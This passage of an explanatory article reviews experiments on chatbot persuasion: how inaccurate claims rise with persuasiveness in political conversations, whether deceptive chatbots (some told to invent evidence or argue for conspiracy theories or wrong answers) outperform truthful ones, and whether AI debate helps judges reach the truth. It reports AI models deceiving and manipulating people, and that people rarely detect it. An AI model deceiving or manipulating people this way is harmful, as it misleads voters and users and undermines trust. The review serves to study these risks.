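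The researchers also varied the prompt, randomly giving each chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or simply being as persuasive as possible. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

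| Change to the AI | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points lower |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | 4.9 points higher |
| OpenAI's March 2025 GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (average of all models) | 16 points lower for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

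The prompt in the last row told the AI to use facts and evidence, but it made the AI's claims less accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%.

The number of claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion that the researchers' changes produced, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had post-trained themselves.

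The number of claims doesn't explain all of the gain in persuasion. In the open models, choosing the reply that an AI predicted would be most persuasive added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The selection presumably also favored something besides quantity, such as which facts the replies used or how they presented them.

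With the combinations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average combination. That works out to about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, up from about 5 and 1, so the AI made far more inaccurate claims, but most of the claims it added were accurate.

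### Did the falsehoods help?

Two things could explain this pattern. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because the AI can invent whatever best supports its argument. Or making more claims might be more persuasive and also produce more false ones as a side effect. An AI that has to come up with 25 claims on housing policy will probably run out of facts it can state accurately and move on to claims it is more likely to get wrong.

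In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary prompt to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

They also fitted a model to all of the randomized conditions in each experiment:

average attitude change = a + b × inaccurate claims + c × total claims

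Here b measures the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. It would be positive if false claims were more persuasive than true ones, but it was not significantly positive in any of the experiments.

Both tests support the researchers' by-product explanation, but neither is very strong. Telling the model to fabricate information raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even at 10 claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim in every four conversations, and an experiment of this size could not detect the effect of so small a change. The equation compares conditions that differ in many ways besides accuracy, and conditions with many claims usually also had many false ones, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

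The training on persuasive conversations is, if anything, better evidence. It raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion. If persuasion depended heavily on false claims, a model that made fewer of them should have become less persuasive.

Press coverage sometimes went further. The subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* presents lying AIs as no less persuasive than truthful ones. The political experiments can't show that, because they never compared an honest chatbot with a thoroughly dishonest one. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain described the result more carefully, saying that inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasive power and that the researchers don't claim inaccurate information is more persuasive.

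### Accuracy in the election experiments

In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's claims scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's. In Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate were also less accurate, by about 5 and 6 points. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, the median accuracy score was 90, and accuracy didn't depend on which side the AI argued for.

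The chatbots had instructions to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, concludes that such instructions don't prevent a chatbot from being less accurate for one side than for the other, because it can exploit gaps in the model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues found the same imbalance in accuracy between Trump and Harris when they had 12 other models write opening messages.

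An AI produced the ratings, so they could be biased. Lin and colleagues compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 articles and found a correlation of 0.79, higher than the 0.62 between the professionals. A group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also agreed on average with its ratings of all 80 statements they reviewed.

Did the less accurate chatbots persuade less? Comparing people who had talked with rival chatbots gives a rough answer:

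| Election | Gain for the left-leaning candidate | Gain for the right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1 points (Harris) | 2.2 points (Trump) |
| Canada | 8.4 (Carney) | 9.8 (Poilievre) |
| Poland | 9.5 (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 (Nawrocki) |

These are changes in the percentage of people who said they would vote for the candidate. The less accurate chatbot did a little worse in two countries and a little better in the third, and the confidence intervals overlap in all three. Since the candidates and their potential voters also differ, this is only weak evidence that inaccuracy has little effect on persuasion.

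### People don't notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the revised version of the comparison with debaters and canvassers. In it, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when it had to write at human speed and length. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

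If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total number of claims. The researchers suggest that persuasion depends on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are accurate. But there were only 13 groups, and nobody randomly varied accuracy, so the gap between 89% and 75% is weak evidence by itself.

More worryingly, participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. People apparently don't penalize an AI for making things up in one conversation, at least on political questions where most people don't know the relevant facts.

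Accuracy also varied widely between models in this study. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Since the audience can't tell the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the AI.

### What would a truth constraint cost in politics?

Restricting an AI to true statements reduces its persuasive effect little or not at all when it argues against a false conspiracy theory. When GPT-4o argued for one, the restriction reduced its effect by about a third in conversations where it kept arguing for the theory, and by more than half when the conversations in which it changed sides are included.

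No experiment on political opinions has yet randomly assigned a truth constraint, but the 2025 figures allow a rough guess. The most persuasive combinations included about 7 inaccurate claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, deleting all of them would remove about 2 of the 15.9 points, and replacing them with accurate claims might not reduce persuasion at all. This assumes that the claims cause the persuasion, and that telling the AI to be accurate doesn't make it more cautious in other ways, as may have happened when GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories.

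The loss of persuasive force would probably also vary with the position being argued. A chatbot arguing for or against a wealth tax could drop its false claims and still have plenty of real evidence to use, while one arguing that the Moon landings were fake would run out much sooner. An AI would probably lose little by being honest wherever true evidence is easy to find, which includes many one-sided political arguments as well as accurate ones. Requiring an AI to be truthful would do little to stop it from moving people towards one side of a policy debate by leaving out the best facts on the other.

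## Why do the studies disagree?

Truthful AI changed beliefs more than deceptive AI in some of the main experiments, and less in others. The experiments also differed in who took part, what participants believed at the start, what the AI was allowed to say and how researchers measured the results.

| Experiment | Who took part | Where they started | Format | What the AI could say | What the researchers measured | Which side came out ahead |
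|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2,044 conspiracy believers | 81 to 84 out of 100 | Three-round conversation | No rule about accuracy, but mostly accurate | Fall in belief against a control group | Truthful (no deceptive side) |
| Danry and colleagues | 589 online participants | About 3.25 out of 5 for true headlines, 2 for false | One written message per headline | Honest or deceptive explanations, written in advance | Absolute change in rating | Deceptive |
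| Liu and colleagues, Claude | 888 quiz takers | 70% right alone | Live chat on each question | Could lie | Agreement rate, and accuracy against solo players | Truthful on agreement, deceptive (barely) on accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek | 559 quiz takers | 75% right alone | Live chat on each question | Could lie | Accuracy against solo players | Deceptive |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026, GPT-4o | 1,906 people unsure about a theory | Between 25 and 75 out of 100 | Conversation of up to ten messages | Could invent evidence | Movement towards the AI's side | Neither |
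| The same, told to be accurate | 818 unsure people | Between 25 and 75 | The same | Accurate statements only | The same | Truthful |
| The same, four newer models | 1,272 unsure people | Between 25 and 75 | The same | Could invent evidence | Belief and mock posts | Varied by model on belief, truthful on posts |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | 934 students and online participants | 21% to 95% sure of their answer | Short chats or one-line hints | Could lie | Switching to the AI's answer | Truthful when people were confident, otherwise neither |

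The 2024 chatbot never argued for a conspiracy theory, so the 2024 conspiracy experiments don't contradict the headline experiment, although these seem to conflict most. The disagreement is among the experiments that included both truthful and deceptive conversations.

### How much room people had to move

Headroom is how far a rating can still move in the direction the persuader pushes. Suppose readers rate a true headline 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and every explanation moves them 40% of the way to the end of the scale it supports. The honest explanation moves them 0.6 points, which is 40% of the 1.5 points up to 5. The deceptive one moves them 1.0 point, which is 40% of the 2.5 points down to 1. The deceptive explanation therefore looks about 1.7 times as effective, the ratio Danry and colleagues found, even though the two are equally strong.

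By the same rule, debunking should move committed believers more than an equally strong argument for the theory. In the first 2024 experiment, people's belief started at about 84 out of 100, and the conversation lowered it by about 17 points, or 20% of the distance to zero. Such an argument for the theory would have closed 20% of the distance to 100, which is about 3 points.

The unsure participants in the first 2026 experiment started at 55 on average, so they could move down by 55 points or up by 45.

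Applying this correction to the published results changes the picture a good deal:

| Experiment | Truthful side moved people | Share of the available room | Deceptive side moved people | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 0.54 points | 31% | 0.94 points | 42% |
| False headlines | 0.39 | 39% | 0.68 | 23% |
| Quiz with Claude | 12.2 | 41% | 15.1 | 22% |
| Quiz with DeepSeek | 8.3 | 34% | 17.5 | 23% |
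| Unsure about a conspiracy theory (first experiment) | 12.1 | 22% | 13.6 | 30% |

Deceptive conversations moved people more points than truthful ones in every row. As a share of the distance people could have moved, the truthful conversations had the larger effect in three rows and the deceptive ones in two.

This correction is rough. It assumes that people move in proportion to how far they could move, and the evidence for that is thin, although debunking did move both believers who started at 84 and unsure people who started at 55 about a fifth of the way to zero. It may also overcorrect in the quiz. Some of the deceptive persuader's apparent room to move people there came from answers they were certain about, so the low share of that room it used partly reflects what people knew.

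A better test is to change how much room people have to improve. When Liu and colleagues dropped the easiest quiz questions, Claude's truthful persuasion overtook its deceptive persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, hard enough that people got about half of them right. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 ended by arguing against an answer the person was unsure about. People switched 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could easily be chance.

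Deception's lead mostly disappears when researchers give truthful and deceptive conversations equal room to change beliefs. Unequal room is the best-tested explanation for why deception changed beliefs more in some experiments, though Danry and colleagues haven't tested it on their headlines.

### What counts as winning

Danry and colleagues' use of absolute change probably doesn't explain their result, since nearly all the movement was in the direction the AI pushed. The choice of measure matters more in the quiz, where truthful Claude had the larger effect on agreement but deceptive Claude had a slightly larger effect on accuracy.

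The 2026 experiment with newer models is the clearest example, because whether promoting or debunking conspiracy theories changed beliefs more depended on the model, even within the same group of people. Claude Opus 4.6 moved beliefs further when it promoted the theories than when it argued against them (23.2 points compared with 17.1). Gemini 3 Pro moved them further when it argued against the theories (25.3 compared with 16.1), and Grok 4 was nearly even.

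Debunking had a larger effect than promotion on whether people would share the mock social media posts, even for the models that were better at promoting theories. Across the four models, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after debunking, and the proportion who would post against it rose by about 22. Promoting the theory raised the proportion willing to post in its favor by at most 9 points.

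Debunking also made people less willing to share conspiracy posts even when it hadn't lowered their belief. Willingness to share must therefore depend on something besides belief, so a claim that truth or deception has the stronger effect is incomplete unless it specifies which outcome was measured.

### What people already knew

Even with equal room, people could be harder to talk out of a true belief because they know some of the reasons for it. The reasoning-question experiments offer the best evidence for this. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which an AI argued against the person's answer and its record of being right or wrong couldn't have affected the comparison. They then estimated how often people switched:

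| How sure the person was | Person wrong, AI right | Person right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The truth had an advantage of about 1 point among people who were only half sure of their answers and 17 points among people who were 90% sure. Nearly all of the 17-point advantage arose because people who were confidently right held on to their answers. Differences in how far people could move can't explain this, because someone who is 90% sure has the same room to move whether their answer is right or wrong.

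The pooled analysis was exploratory. In the preregistered test, people discussed questions they were about 90% sure of. GPT-5 changed their minds 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was much larger for human persuaders (65% and 33%).

Confidence also isn't the same as knowledge. To test the effect of knowledge directly, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group of participants about a subject before the AI argued with them, and none of these experiments did.

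Some of truth's advantage came from AI persuaders conceding. They conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. The hardest false answer to defend was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and it conceded 54% of the time. Excluding conversations with concessions slightly reduced the overall advantage of truth but strengthened the link with confidence.

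Differences in prior knowledge fit most of the results in the table. People who are unsure about a conspiracy theory presumably know little that would help them catch a lie, and truthful and deceptive conversations changed their beliefs about equally. The headline results fit less well. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic gave more accurate ratings, but a wrong verdict shifted their ratings about as much as everyone else's. However, they rated their own knowledge, and feeling informed about a topic may help much less than knowing the answer to the question.

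### Whether the claims were new

Danry and colleagues suggest that deception may have an advantage because surprising claims feel more informative. They cite research on why false news spreads faster than true news, but they didn't measure how novel their explanations seemed.

Participants in the first 2026 bunking experiment rated the bunking chatbot higher for new information (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the debunking one). But the two chatbots changed beliefs by about the same amount, so any benefit from novelty must have been small or offset by something else. Participants also gave these ratings after the conversation, and those who had just changed their minds may have been more generous.

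If invented evidence made the bunking chatbot seem informative, its ratings should have been better when it made more false claims. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the gap in ratings between the bunking and debunking chatbots didn't depend significantly on how many claims were false. That analysis may contain an error, though, because the paper says the gap favored the debunking chatbot, which contradicts the first two experiments.

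Novelty is therefore a guess that fits some of the results. A good test would show the same false claim to people who had and hadn't heard it before, and check whether the AI's argument works better on those who hadn't.

### One message or a conversation

Participants in Danry and colleagues' study read a single message and couldn't question it. Most of the other deceptive AIs in the table held conversations, in which people could ask about anything that seemed doubtful, and this might give true claims an advantage.

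In the third reasoning-question experiment, some people chatted with GPT-4.5, while others saw a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Among people who never learned whether their answers were right, the chats persuaded 81% of the time when the answer was true and 48% when it was false. The hints persuaded 25% of the time when the answer was true and 32% when it was false, so truth had an advantage only when people had an argument to examine.

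This is suggestive, but the AI was always right with some people and always wrong with others, so the effect of a claim's truth is mixed up with the effect of the AI's record. The gap was also small on the first question, and a bare hint is a much weaker message than one of Danry and colleagues' explanations. To test format properly, researchers would have to present the same deceptive argument to some people as a message and to others as a conversation.

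The number of conversations matters too, at least when people can find out that the AI is wrong. On the last question of the third experiment, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the person was about 95% sure of. When people knew how the AI had done on the previous four questions, it talked 67% of them out of the correct answer if it had been right every time and 21% if it had been wrong every time. Without this feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

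Quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiments grew more resistant to deception without any feedback, which seems to conflict with this. Prior knowledge may explain the difference, since the quiz takers could answer 70% or more of their questions alone, while most people would score close to chance on the reasoning questions.

### Permission to lie

Nearly all the deceptive AIs in the table were free to invent evidence, so this freedom can't explain why their results differ. Losing it does explain why the truthful side won when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate.

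AIs that can lie tend to do so, which leaves little evidence about subtler kinds of deception. In the reasoning-question experiments, the AIs made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer and in 7% of those in which they argued for the right one. Across all 3,563 conversations, including those with human persuaders, only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones.

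The studies may disagree partly because they cover different subjects. Few true facts support a wrong answer to a physics problem, so results about lying on such questions may not carry over to an AI that uses true statements to mislead people about politics.

### When someone answers back

In all the experiments in the table, people heard one side at a time, so a persuader could leave out whatever hurt its case, with no opponent motivated to point it out.

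Researchers have studied this mainly as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. They hoped that keeping up a lie would be harder than refuting one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't see, and repeated each debate with the sides swapped. The debates helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. This is encouraging because extra persuasive skill could have helped the side defending the wrong answer instead. Later results are mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). When the debaters have no information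 the judge lacks, a debate doesn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

Two newer experiments tested debates on people who already had an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge 121 claims about the disease. The participants read and questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and the adviser, and chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

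| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The truth gained when both sides spoke, and didn't when only one did.

Rahman and colleagues' data on the single adviser also show how headroom can hide an advantage for the truth. The adviser changed the judge's mind in 62 of 83 cases (74.7%) when it was right and the judge was wrong, and in 71 of 140 cases (50.7%) when it was wrong and the judge was right. It was clearly more persuasive when it was right, yet accuracy fell in these sessions because there were more correct judges to mislead than wrong ones to correct.

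The debate mainly helped people keep the right answers they already had. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. For sceptics, final accuracy differed by under 5 points between the two formats, which could have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues' result is less certain than the 16-point gain suggests. Their percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, and the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, and a rough calculation puts the standard error of that difference at nearly 8. Even after reading the debate, people were only slightly more accurate than chance.

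The evidence gives good reason to expect truth to do better when both sides can argue, but this can't explain why the one-sided experiments disagree with each other, since none of them included an opponent. The bunking experiments come closest, because a second chatbot rebutted the first one's claims and more than reversed the rise in belief, but the first chatbot had no chance to reply.

The debates were also unusually fair, because both debaters were the same model with the same number of turns, and the judge had to hear both. Someone who asks a single chatbot about a conspiracy theory is like the judge with one adviser.
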